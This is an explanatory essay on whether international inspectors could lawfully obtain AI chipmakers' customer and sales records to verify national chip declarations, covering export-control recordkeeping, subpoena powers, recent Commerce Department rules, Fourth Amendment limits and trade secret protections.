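# Legal and commercial obstacles to compelling chipmakers to share customer records with inspectors

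## What a chipmaker's customer records show and who would inspect them

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors for training and running large AI models. Nvidia's data-centre chips are the best known. Several research groups have proposed international agreements under which states would limit these chips, or at least report what they hold and accept monitoring. Any such agreement needs a way to check whether a state has reported everything. The companies that design, make and sell the chips already keep orders, contracts, invoices, shipping papers and the statements in which buyers declare who will use the chips and for what. An inspector from an international body could compare these customer records with a state's own figures. Whether the inspector may see them depends on trade secret law, confidentiality clauses in sales contracts, competition and data protection law, and how far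 a state's power over foreign companies extends.

The reason for counting chips is mostly practical. An AI model is the product of data, algorithms and computation, and *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that computing hardware is the easiest of these to control because it is a physical asset. It also comes from very few companies. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a manufacturer of chips that other companies design), makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart,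 2024) suggests that looking for secret data centres is less promising, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many smaller sites.

A national declaration is a state's formal statement of the chips it holds. In Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, the declaration is a register that is due within 120 days of the agreement taking effect and must be renewed at least every 90 days. It lists the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025.

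A state writes its own declaration of its chips, and its officials can overlook some or leave them out on purpose. Sales records avoid this problem when the seller is in another country, because the declaring state can't edit a foreign company's invoices. This protection is weaker for the United States, where Nvidia is based, and for China, where Huawei makes accelerators, because many of the relevant records are within reach of the government whose declaration inspectors are checking.

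Outsiders can find out who owns many of the chips without seeing the records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research institute Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China. The rest belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unidentified owners, and could easily include the chips in a hidden data centre.

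### One order, from the foundry to the data centre

A hypothetical order of 8,000 accelerators ends up in a data centre in state X. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the channels such an order can take. What each company can see along the way is partly inferred from that description.

A chip designer such as Nvidia has its chips made at a foundry. The foundry's records show how many chips it produced, for which designer and when. They probably don't show who will run the finished chips, because the foundry has no commercial need to know. Production counts still give a useful upper limit on sales, since a designer can't sell more new chips than foundries have made for it.

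The designer sells the 8,000 accelerators to a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo. Its invoice lists the model, quantity, date and builder's name. The delivery address may be a factory in a third country, in which case state X doesn't appear in the designer's shipping papers. The builder fits eight accelerators into each server and bills its customer for 1,000 servers, so anyone comparing the two invoices has to convert servers back into chips.

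That customer may be a distributor. The few large distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely sell to end customers. They sell through many resellers, most of them small and scattered around the world. The reseller knows who operates the data centre, and the operator has the delivery receipts and, if it keeps one, an inventory. Some large customers buy directly from the designer, in which case a single invoice may document the whole chain from designer to operator.

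A designer may know more than its invoices show, because US export rules require a seller who notices warning signs to ask questions and forbid it from deliberately avoiding the answers. But no company in the supply chain is certain to have complete information. Adding the companies' figures together would also count chips more than once, since the designer, builder, distributor and reseller would each report the same 8,000 chips, for a total of 32,000.

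Avellar and Grunewald think it is infeasible to follow every chip through this network. They suggest tracing a random sample, mostly from direct sales by US companies and their foreign subsidiaries. Once a foreign company owns the chips, tracking them may be impractical without a formal arrangement between governments. They rate document checks as unintrusive but low in effectiveness, because people can forge papers and hide behind obscure corporate structures. Sellers' own staff are part of that risk. A 2026 US indictment accuses three men with ties to Super Micro, one of them an executive, of conspiring to smuggle chips to China, allegedly using dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to fool inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald were rating checks for enforcing US export controls, and a government determined to cheat on a treaty would presumably be harder to catch with such checks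 than a smuggler.

### A worked example: state X

In an example with invented numbers, state X declares 400,000 accelerators. Vendor records, with duplicates removed, show that 460,000 were shipped to the country. Of these, 30,000 later went to other countries and 10,000 are out of service.

460,000 − 30,000 − 10,000 = 420,000 accelerators that should still be there

420,000 − 400,000 = 20,000 unexplained

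The two subtractions need evidence beyond the records of the original sale. Those records show cumulative shipments, not current stock, as Avellar and Grunewald point out for US export filings. Evidence of re-export would come from customs data or from the company that resold the chips. For retired chips, Scher and colleagues propose counting a broken accelerator as working until the international body has certified its destruction. If state X had no certificates for its 10,000 retired chips, the gap would be 30,000.

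A gap of 20,000 chips doesn't prove cheating. Some of the chips may be in a warehouse or on a ship, and the declaration may have an earlier cut-off date than the sales data. Under the MIRI draft's threshold, 1,250 small owners with 16 H100s each could also hold all 20,000 without any of those chips belonging in the register.

A gap of zero doesn't clear state X either. Vendor records list smuggled chips under the country where they were legally sold, so the discrepancy would appear as shipments that the transit country can't account for. This is a major weakness, as Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The records also omit chips from before they begin, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that a developer could combine old, unregistered hardware with newer chips that inspectors track.

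Twenty thousand missing accelerators could be enough for a prohibited training run. Scher and colleagues' draft prohibits training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which by their figures would take 10,000 H100s about 1.2 days. Twice as many would take about 14 hours. Satellites might not find the missing chips, because Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at a facility of about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s. Three sites with fewer than 7,000 each could therefore escape notice, and the discrepancy in the sales data might be the first sign that anything is wrong.

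Finding it takes only some of what a commercial file contains.

| Field | What the check uses it for |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Supplies the 460,000 |
| Model | Separates accelerators from other chips and allows conversion to a common unit (20,000 chips half as fast as an H100 equal 10,000 H100s) |
| Date | Matches shipments to the declaration's cut-off |
| Destination | Assigns the chips to state X and not to the country of the server factory |
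| Consignee (the party that receives the goods) | Helps to remove duplicates and tells the inspector where to look next |
| Price and discounts | Nothing |
| Delivery forecasts | Nothing, since no chip has moved yet |

The consignee is the awkward entry in these records. Once someone has removed the duplicates, the subtraction works without customers' names, and serial numbers would remove duplicates more cleanly where every company records them. But an inspector who finds 20,000 chips missing and has no names can do little except ask state X. Price might become relevant if the inspector suspected a false invoice and wanted to compare it with the bank transfer, though that would be a fraud investigation rather than a count. An ordinary invoice also lists price and quantity on the same page, so someone would have to separate them before sharing the quantities.

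### What the published proposals ask of chipmakers

Scher and colleagues come closest to asking for chipmakers' full sales records. Under Article VI of their draft, an international technical body would coordinate the monitoring of new chips through production, sale, transfer and installation. For chips already in circulation, an appendix calls for several years of sales records from chip companies (it names Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Huawei, and start-ups such as Cerebras), distributors and server builders. Domestic authorities would receive the complete records, while international inspectors "could conduct spot checks on limited samples". This division would protect chipmakers commercially, whether or not that is its purpose, because most of the customer list would stay with domestic authorities. Scher and colleagues also list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.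 Their notes on AI training mention trade secrets by name, but in reference to the training data that inspectors would see.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) approaches the same facts from outside the company. Its ten methods include analyzing customs data, monitoring payments to chipmakers, and inspecting chip factories to work out how much they can produce, but not reviewing the seller's own books. It mentions trade secrets only briefly, noting that inspectors at a site may get only enough access to rule out a violation.

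Scher and Thiergart suggest that the count could start from states' own reports plus physical inspections, or from monitoring at the fabrication plants. Cameras or features on the chips themselves would then keep track of them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat the search for hidden chips as one of several goals. Confidentiality is central to their design, but they define it as protecting sensitive information, "especially models, data, and code". Harack and colleagues likewise discuss a trade-off between transparency and security, and their concern is mainly about revealing what a state computes. These secrets belong to whoever uses the chips, whereas a list of who bought them is a different kind of secret that belongs to other companies.

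Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations and six include the tracking of production. Their comparison covers only technical feasibility, and they write that legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions "are not assessed". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip registry to the accounting of nuclear material and rates the registry feasible in the near term. That may well be right about the database, but it doesn't settle who could make a reseller in a third country fill it in.

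All eight are proposals, and Avellar and Grunewald, writing in September 2026, still describe international AI agreements as a future possibility. No agreement in force appears to give international inspectors access to chipmakers' sales records. Governments collect some of this information under their own laws, mainly for export controls.

### Three recipients and three legal acts

Suppose the designer's compliance officer has a single file listing every shipment to state X. Who asks for that file matters a great deal legally.

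A chip designer's own government can demand customer records under a statute and enforce the demand in its courts. Confidentiality clauses in the designer's contracts usually allow disclosure that the law requires. Domestic secrecy rules then govern what officials may do with the records.

A foreign government has no such automatic authority over the company. Depending on the wording, the contract's exception may not cover its order. The designer's home state may also have a blocking statute, which forbids companies to give certain information to foreign authorities without permission. The officials who receive the file are bound by their own country's secrecy laws, and that country may have a competing chip industry.

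An international inspector has no legislature or police force to call on, so the right to see a chipmaker's customer records has to come from a treaty. In many legal systems, a treaty does not bind private companies until national law implements it. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. After the United States ratified it, Congress passed an implementation act in 1998 that, together with Commerce Department regulations, applied the treaty's rules to American companies.

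The company can also give the file to a national authority (the government office that collects such data), which then passes it to the international body. This second step, called onward disclosure, needs its own legal basis. An official who obtained the shipment list to decide on export licences may have no power to send it abroad. The MIRI draft's arrangement, which gives full records to domestic authorities and samples to inspectors, depends on onward disclosure. Records of the 8,000 accelerators might require several such disclosures, because the foundry answers to the authorities in Taiwan, the designer to those in the United States, and the reseller to those of whatever country it has registered in.

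## How governments already obtain chip sales records

The US government already requires chipmakers to keep sales records and can force them to hand the records over. It does this mainly to enforce export controls, which require a company to have a licence to send listed goods abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls on AI chips under the Export Administration Regulations.

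### Record-keeping, subpoenas and surveys

Under Part 762 of the regulations, anyone who takes part in a regulated export must keep the contracts, invoices, correspondence and accounts for five years. The period runs from the export, or from any later re-export or diversion that the company knows about. If an official asks for a record during that period, the company may not destroy it without permission, even after the five years are up.

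In December 2026, this duty to keep records covers exports made since December 2021. That includes every export of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, but not the first exports of the older A100, from 2020. Inspectors who wanted to count all the chips already in use might find that companies had lawfully thrown away some of the earliest records.

Section 4820 of title 50 of the U.S. Code allows the Secretary of Commerce to "require, inspect, and obtain books, records, and any other information" from anyone subject to the export control statute. The Secretary can also issue a subpoena, a formal order to testify or produce documents, to "any person", which could include a bank that handled a payment or a freight company that moved the servers. If the recipient refuses, a federal court can hold a hearing and order compliance, then punish anyone who disobeys for contempt. The privilege against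 self-incrimination does not excuse anyone from producing records, although an individual who claims it gets some immunity from prosecution.

The bureau can also require ongoing reporting through its regulations. Companies have little chance to stop such a rule in advance, because the U.S. Code exempts export control from the usual requirement to publish a draft rule and invite comments. The same provision prevents companies from suing under the statute normally used to challenge agency rules. A company could still try to argue that a rule violates the Constitution or goes beyond what Congress authorised.

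Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, allows the president to obtain information, reports and records from any person, even when no export is involved. The Commerce Department uses this power for mandatory surveys of industries that matter to defence, though its 2021 survey of the chip supply chain was voluntary. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. Before each inquiry, officials must define its scope and purpose and check that no other agency already has adequate data. The power also depends on renewal, because Congress passed most of the act for limited periods.

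In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to order the owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, to report each cluster's location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department finished the regulation that would have made the reports routine. The order was probably the closest the United States has come to a national declaration of its chips, although its threshold would leave out nearly every cluster that the MIRI draft would register.

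### The foundry rule of January 2025

A foundry has to know whether a chip it makes is powerful enough to need an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that a designer could misstate the chip's performance, and that the designer's contract could forbid the foundry to analyse the design file to check. The bureau therefore based its new rule on the manufacturing process and the number of transistors, which can be determined without the design file.

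The rule works roughly as follows:

1. The foundry must presume that any logic chip made with an advanced process (16 nanometres or smaller) is a controlled data-centre chip. Under the original rule, it then needed a licence to export the chip to any country.
2. The foundry can overcome this presumption if it or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer transistors than a set limit, initially 30 billion.
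3. It can also overcome the presumption if the designer has a status that the bureau calls "approved" or "authorized". Approved designers have applied to a committee of US officials, which has put them on a published list. Authorized designers are companies from Taiwan and certain countries friendly to the United States that haven't yet been through this process.
4. To count as authorized, the designer must agree to give the foundry the information that the bureau wants.
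5. The foundry reports to the bureau every quarter under section 743.9 of the regulations. It names the designer and lists the product, the model and the quantity. It also supplies a vetting form with the results of its checks on the designer.

A designer can refuse these terms to keep its orders private, but it then loses authorized status, and the foundry may need a licence to ship its chips. Most companies would presumably rather accept the quarterly report. An international agreement could use the same method to get information from foreign designers without needing a foreign court to enforce an order.

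Approval doesn't seem to involve much paperwork. In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* moved the application deadline to 31 December. The bureau estimated that the extension would produce 20 more approved designers and 385 more hours of work, or about 19 hours per designer. The estimate doesn't include what a designer might lose if its order volumes leaked.

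The quarterly reports leave out most AI chips, which limits their use for counting chips. They cover only sales for authorized designers, and Nvidia was on the first list of approved designers instead. This focus makes sense for catching smugglers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it wanted better reporting on newer customers, who may pose a higher risk. The reports will probably cover even fewer chips from the end of 2026, when a designer can be authorized only for 180 days while it waits for a decision on its application. If the application succeeds, the designer moves to the approved list and its chips drop out of the reports.

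### What changed in November 2026

A further rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It responds to a gap in the earlier controls, under which a Chinese company that couldn't buy restricted chips could still rent them in another country's data centre. It is an interim final rule, so companies must obey it while the agency takes comments, until 19 January 2027. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order.

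Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a US measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The limit applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting chips between sites.

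The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau thinks smugglers are especially likely to divert chips from these countries. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule now requires foundries to get a licence to ship certain data-centre chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. Israeli designers can't become authorized, so any that aren't already approved face immediate disruption.

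Under the rule, an exporter must obtain information about how a foreign data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone from China, Macau or the embargoed countries owns or controls them. Holland & Knight write that if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the exporter knows about the forbidden use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a refusal more mildly, as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. The two accounts are compatible because, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a refusal is a warning sign that establishes knowledge unless the exporter resolves it.

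Suppose the operator in state X that ordered 8,000 accelerators plans to rent out some of their computing power, and the American designer asks who owns the operator's customers. If the operator refuses to answer and the designer can't resolve the doubt another way, the designer needs a licence before it can ship. If the operator answers, the designer has to keep the answer on file, and US officials can demand that file under section 4820. The US government can therefore learn about a foreign company's customers without sending that company an order. It wouldn't necessarily get a full customer list, because the designer has to find out whether people from particular countries own or control the customers, and the operator could perhaps answer that without naming every customer.

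The rule also creates a monthly report, in a new section 743.10, that would be more useful for counting chips. An exporter can skip the licence for the five countries if the buyer or end user is American or has an American parent company, but only if it reports the sale. The report is due on the first business day of the next month. National Law Review lists its contents, which overlap almost completely with what an inspector would need:

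| Needed to check a national declaration | In the monthly report |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Yes |
| Model | Product name, stock number, export classification and processing performance |
| Date | Date of the transaction |
| Destination | Ultimate destination |
| Consignee | The parties, their ultimate parents and any additional end users |

The published list of contents doesn't include price or delivery forecasts. So the US government has already designed a form that collects the useful part of a sales file and leaves out much of the commercially sensitive part. For now, the form applies to one group of customers in five countries.

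Parts of the rule may not survive in their current form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations. The bureau had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that authority. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls several of the bureau's claims about older data-centre arrangements "contestable". A successful challenge could remove the duty to ask about a data centre's customers. It would threaten the reports on physical shipments less, because controlling the export of goods is the core of what the statute authorises.

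### Nvidia as a witness

Prosecutors can obtain the same records in criminal cases. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas in its investigations into chip smuggling to China, according to *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*, a December 2026 Bloomberg story in The Straits Times that relies on unnamed sources. Prosecutors, who regarded Nvidia as a witness rather than a target, wanted information about the alleged diversion of Super Micro servers and about a company called Megaspeed International, which has denied wrongdoing.

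Nvidia complied, according to the same sources, and said on 1 December that "we cooperate with all government requests for information". The Straits Times notes that US authorities often subpoena companies that are not under investigation. This is fairly good evidence that a chipmaker will hand over customer information when its own government demands it, even if the customers would prefer otherwise.

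The prosecutors' case is weaker evidence that inspectors could obtain a general count of chips. The prosecutors already had a suspect and could ask about particular transactions, whereas an inspector checking a national declaration starts without a suspect and needs figures for every sale to the country. Nvidia might resist such a large demand more strongly, especially if the figures were going to leave the United States.

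### Proposed records and rules elsewhere

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the Senate and the House in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department something closer to a general count of exported chips. Its main purpose is to make exported chips able to report their location. As introduced, the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user. Companies with export licences would have to supply the information.

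Unlike ordinary sales records, a record like this would show where the chips are now. Its accuracy would depend on honest updates from whoever has the chips, or on the location feature working. The bill would let the Secretary decide whether to keep the record.

Other governments impose comparable duties. The European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods (civilian goods that also have military uses) requires exporters to keep records for at least five years. The records must identify the goods, the quantity, the exporter and the consignee, and also the end use and end user if the exporter knows them. The American monthly report contains nearly the same information, but under the EU regulation exporters keep it in their files until an official asks for it. The EU requirement also covers only goods on the EU's control list.

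Malaysia announced in July 2025 that companies would need a permit to export powerful AI chips of US origin or move them through the country, and must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. Notices like these would let an inspector compare the chips that legally entered Malaysia with those that legally left, and ask to see the rest, though they won't help much with smugglers who don't file them.

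### Hotel registers and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of business records as well as homes. The leading recent case is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), which concerned a city law requiring hotels to record their guests' details, keep the register for 90 days and show it to any police officer who asked. A hotelier who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection requirement by five votes to four, because hoteliers had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment for refusing it. The Court left the duty to keep the register in place.

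The Court required little beyond this opportunity for review. An officer can issue an administrative subpoena without a judge's approval and without suspecting a crime, as long as the recipient can challenge it before complying. If the officer reasonably suspects that the hotelier will alter the register before the hearing, the officer can guard it until then.

A subpoena under section 4820 appears to meet this standard, since the company gets a court hearing before anyone can punish it for contempt. The separate power to "inspect" books is more doubtful, because the section provides no review for it. If officials arrived at a chipmaker's office without notice and threatened to penalize the company unless it opened its sales database immediately, the company would have a good argument under *Patel*.

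The government might reply that chipmaking is a closely regulated industry, in which officials can sometimes inspect without a warrant or prior review. *Patel* makes this argument difficult, because the majority counted only four industries that the Court had ever put in this category: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Hotels didn't qualify even though they need licences, partly because running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public. AI chips could differ in that respect, at least if Congress had just approved a treaty because it considered them dangerous. But American companies can currently sell accelerators to each other without a licence, which makes it hard to argue that the industry is closely regulated.

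Prior review may not matter much for a count of past sales. The invoices will still exist after a hearing, and a chipmaker that destroyed them to frustrate a subpoena would be committing a crime. Prior review is a bigger problem for surprise visits to a warehouse, because someone could move the chips before the review is finished.

Requirements to report sales regularly seem easier to defend in court than inspections. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a requirement that banks report large domestic cash transactions to the Treasury, rejecting the banks' Fourth Amendment challenge. A chipmaker that made the same objection to monthly sales reports would have to explain why records of chip sales deserve more protection than records of cash transactions.

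### Domestic sales and treaty inspections

An agreement that limits AI chips would have to count the ones that American companies sell to American customers. Section 4820 is poorly suited to this because the Secretary may use its powers "in order to enforce this subchapter", and the subchapter is about exports, re-exports and "in-country transfers". The statute defines an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user within a foreign country, so the term does not cover a sale from California to Texas.

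Officials can still obtain some domestic sales data. If they suspect that a buyer in Texas is a front for smugglers, the seller's invoice is evidence of a possible illegal export. Licence conditions can also require domestic totals. Under conditions published in the Federal Register in January 2026, a company's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of its shipments of that product to US customers for use in the United States. A company that had sold 200,000 accelerators at home could send at most 100,000 to China. To prove that it had stayed under the limit, it would have to disclose its US total, but not the names of its US customers.

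A demand for records of every domestic sale would be much easier to challenge. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency's demand for information must be within its authority, reasonably specific and relevant to the inquiry. A court might well find a demand for every domestic record too broad, even if the bureau argued that any domestic buyer might become a smuggler.

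Section 705 of the Defense Production Act looks more promising for domestic sales because it isn't limited to exports. The act allows surveys of industry's capacity to support national defence, and a survey of who owns America's AI chips would probably qualify. It is less clear whether officials could use the act to collect figures mainly so that a foreign inspector could check whether the United States was keeping its promises. They could argue that arms control is part of national defence, but no court decision seems to settle the point.

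The case for using existing law is stronger for exported chips. Congress listed carrying out international agreements as one purpose of export control, and section 4820's secrecy clause covers information that the government has obtained or provided under a treaty. The Bureau of Industry and Security already requires exporters of certain sensitive goods to report the goods' classification and the number of units in each shipment. The United States uses these reports to exchange information with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. Shipments to Wassenaar members are exempt from reporting, so a chip count that relied on these reports would miss exports to Japan and most of Europe.

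The bureau could probably extend such a report to all exports of AI chips by changing its regulations. An international inspector still couldn't use section 4820 to demand the underlying invoices, because Congress gave that power to the Secretary of Commerce. If the Secretary declined to issue a subpoena, for example because the records might reveal an American violation, nothing in the statute would allow the inspector to go to court instead.

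## Trade secret law and what officials may pass on

Trade secret law does little to stop a government from collecting a chipmaker's customer records. It matters more when officials want to show those records to an international inspector. In the United States, an official who discloses them without legal authority can go to prison, and the government may have to compensate the company for its losses.

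### When a customer list is a trade secret

Under section 1839 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, business information of any kind is a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and the information must be valuable because people who could profit from it don't know it and can't easily find it out by proper means.

The European Union's test is nearly the same. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) defines a trade secret as information that people who normally deal with such matters don't generally know and can't readily get, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect. The directive's preamble gives information on customers and suppliers as an example. Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's intellectual property agreement, uses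 almost the same words, so most countries in the chip trade have to protect roughly the same things.

In the hypothetical order of 8,000 accelerators, the price is the clearest trade secret, because a rival designer who knew it could undercut it and other customers could demand the same discount. The quantity is valuable too, though perhaps more to the buyer than to the seller, because competing AI developers could use it to work out how much computing power the buyer will soon have. Both lose value with age; a discount from 2021, for example, is a poor guide to what a chip would sell for today.

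A customer's name is harder to protect as a trade secret when the customer is a large technology company widely known to buy Nvidia chips. But a complete customer list can be a trade secret even if many of the names on it are public, because the EU Trade Secrets Directive and TRIPS protect information "as a body" as well as item by item. A reseller's list of small data centres in Malaysia would almost certainly qualify.

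National totals are harder to classify. If several companies sold the 460,000 chips that went to state X, the total probably doesn't reveal anyone's trade secret. But if one operator bought nearly all of them, anyone who knows that can estimate the operator's purchases from the total, so even a total without names can reveal a trade secret.

### Why obeying a lawful demand is not misappropriation

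US law calls the wrongful acquisition, use or disclosure of a trade secret "misappropriation". Acquisition is wrongful if done by improper means, such as theft, bribery or persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy. The definition of improper means excludes "any other lawful means of acquisition", and a valid subpoena is a lawful means. So a chipmaker can't defeat a subpoena just by showing that its customer list is a trade secret, although it can ask for protection against leaks.

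The EU directive addresses this more directly. Article 3(2) treats a disclosure as lawful to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it. Article 1(2) also preserves rules that require companies to give trade secrets to public authorities and rules that let those authorities disclose what companies have submitted. The preamble adds that officials keep any existing duties of confidentiality. So if a German order requires a German reseller to hand over a file containing a designer's prices, the reseller's disclosure is lawful, but the official who receives the file may still have to keep it secret.

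A letter from an international inspector would not be EU or national law, so the reseller couldn't rely on Article 3(2) to answer it until EU or German law had implemented the treaty.

TRIPS leaves governments similar freedom. Its members must let companies prevent disclosures "contrary to honest commercial practices", and a footnote gives breach of contract and breach of confidence as examples. Complying with a legal order hardly fits that description. TRIPS has a stricter rule for data that companies submit to governments, but it applies only to test data for new medicines and farm chemicals. WTO members therefore seem free to agree to let inspectors see chip sales records. An official who broke a promise of secrecy might still commit the breach of confidence that the footnote mentions.

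Under the US definition, too, someone who received a secret under a duty to protect it can misappropriate it by passing it on without the owner's consent. Section 1833 of the same title exempts the "otherwise lawful" activities of American government bodies, but whether a particular handover is lawful depends on the secrecy rules for officials.

### What the export control statute allows

Section 4820 of title 50, which gives the Commerce Department its power to demand export records, also limits their disclosure. Under subsection (h), officials may not release to the public licence applications, evidence from investigations or anything companies submit under a reporting requirement, unless the Secretary of Commerce determines that doing so is in the national interest. The subsection would therefore cover the monthly chip reports that began in November 2026.

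The U.S. Code names several recipients inside the American government. A congressional committee with jurisdiction can get the records if its chair or senior minority member asks. The restrictions also don't allow officials to withhold them from the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress. Agencies that enforce export controls must share relevant information with each other, and other federal agencies can receive licensing and enforcement data case by case. The subsection doesn't name any foreign government or international body.

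An inspector might still be able to get the data despite that omission. The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* (1981) considered whether an earlier version of the secrecy clause let the Commerce Department give export data to federal law enforcement and intelligence agencies. It concluded that the clause prohibited only disclosure to the public. It also reasoned that if the Secretary of Commerce could publish information in the national interest, the Secretary could take the smaller step of showing it to another agency. The Secretary could make one decision covering a whole class of records, and the president could order the Secretary to make it, as President Carter had done.

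The same reasoning could extend to an inspector. Sharing a file in confidence isn't publication, and a Secretary who may release the file publicly can presumably show it to one person. The current subsection also protects information that the government has "furnished in connection with any international agreement", which suggests that officials can sometimes furnish it.

There are good arguments on the other side. For most of the data, the Justice Department relied on the Paperwork Reduction Act, which lets federal agencies exchange information they collect on standard forms. That act makes the receiving agency's staff liable to the same penalties for a leak as the staff who collected the data, but it doesn't extend those penalties to international inspectors. Congress also wrote the earlier clause partly to protect exporters from foreign competitors. In the 1979 debate, Representative Dante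 Fascell said that customers' names and the prices of goods were, and should be, trade secrets. An inspector whose home country has its own chip industry would raise a similar concern.

The Secretary can probably authorise disclosure to an inspector, but would be wise to make an explicit national-interest finding first. This permission is a fragile basis for a treaty because the Secretary could later withdraw it.

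Other sources of sales data have similar rules. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Richard Lessner v. United States Department of Commerce* (1987), Congress made the same kind of exception for shippers' export declarations, the forms in which exporters described each shipment before electronic filings replaced them. For surveys under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the president decides whether to allow disclosure, based on whether secrecy would harm national defence. That clause restricts all disclosure, not just disclosure to the public.

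### The names of licence holders

*Lessner* shows how broadly a court may read the protection for exporters. In March 1985, Richard Lessner filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the names of American companies and individuals licensed to export to the Soviet Union. The Commerce Department refused, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the refusal under the Act's Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute protects.

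Lessner hadn't asked for prices or quantities, but the judges thought a competitor could learn about the exporter's business by combining a name with published information, such as a general description of the goods. They also concluded that Congress had wanted a clear rule so that courts wouldn't have to assess how sensitive each item was.

Representative Dan Quayle had proposed a compromise under which the government would publish the type of goods, quantity, destination and end use six months after issuing a licence, but keep the parties' names, the value and the price secret. An inspector could have used the published fields to calculate how many chips were licensed for export to a given state, but not who had bought them or whether the seller had shipped them all. The House rejected the proposal in favour of greater secrecy. But the proposal concerned publication, and Congress could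 still decide to give an inspector the same fields in confidence.

### Confidential business information after *Argus Leader*

Some chip records may fall outside the export control statute, such as domestic sales figures that a company gives an agency voluntarily. For those records, the relevant protection is Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government has obtained from someone else.

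For decades, before treating information that a company had been forced to submit as confidential, courts generally required evidence that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked the Agriculture Department for each participating shop's annual food-stamp payments. The Court held, six to three, that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It didn't decide whether the assurance is essential.

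The number of chips a designer sold to each customer is similar to the figures at issue in *Argus Leader*, which showed how much each shop took in food stamps. Since that decision, the designer no longer has to prove that a rival could use the figures against it. The agency holding the records decides whether to release them, and a requester who is refused can sue. An international inspector has no special status and could file a request like anyone else, but would probably receive the same refusal.

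A badly written treaty could weaken this protection. If officials told chipmakers that the international body might publish company figures, the government would have given no clear assurance of privacy, and a rival might be able to obtain the figures by filing a request with the US government. A written duty of secrecy for the international body would make that less likely.

### The official who hands over the file

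Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets officials withhold records but doesn't require them to. The prohibition on disclosure comes from the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905), which applies to federal officers and employees. An official who violates it faces a fine or up to a year in prison, and loses their job.

Besides trade secrets, the act protects the "amount or source of any income", and a customer is a source of income. It could therefore restrict an official from disclosing a chipmaker's invoices even if the customer list isn't legally a trade secret. The act forbids disclosure "in any manner", which would include showing the invoices privately to an inspector.

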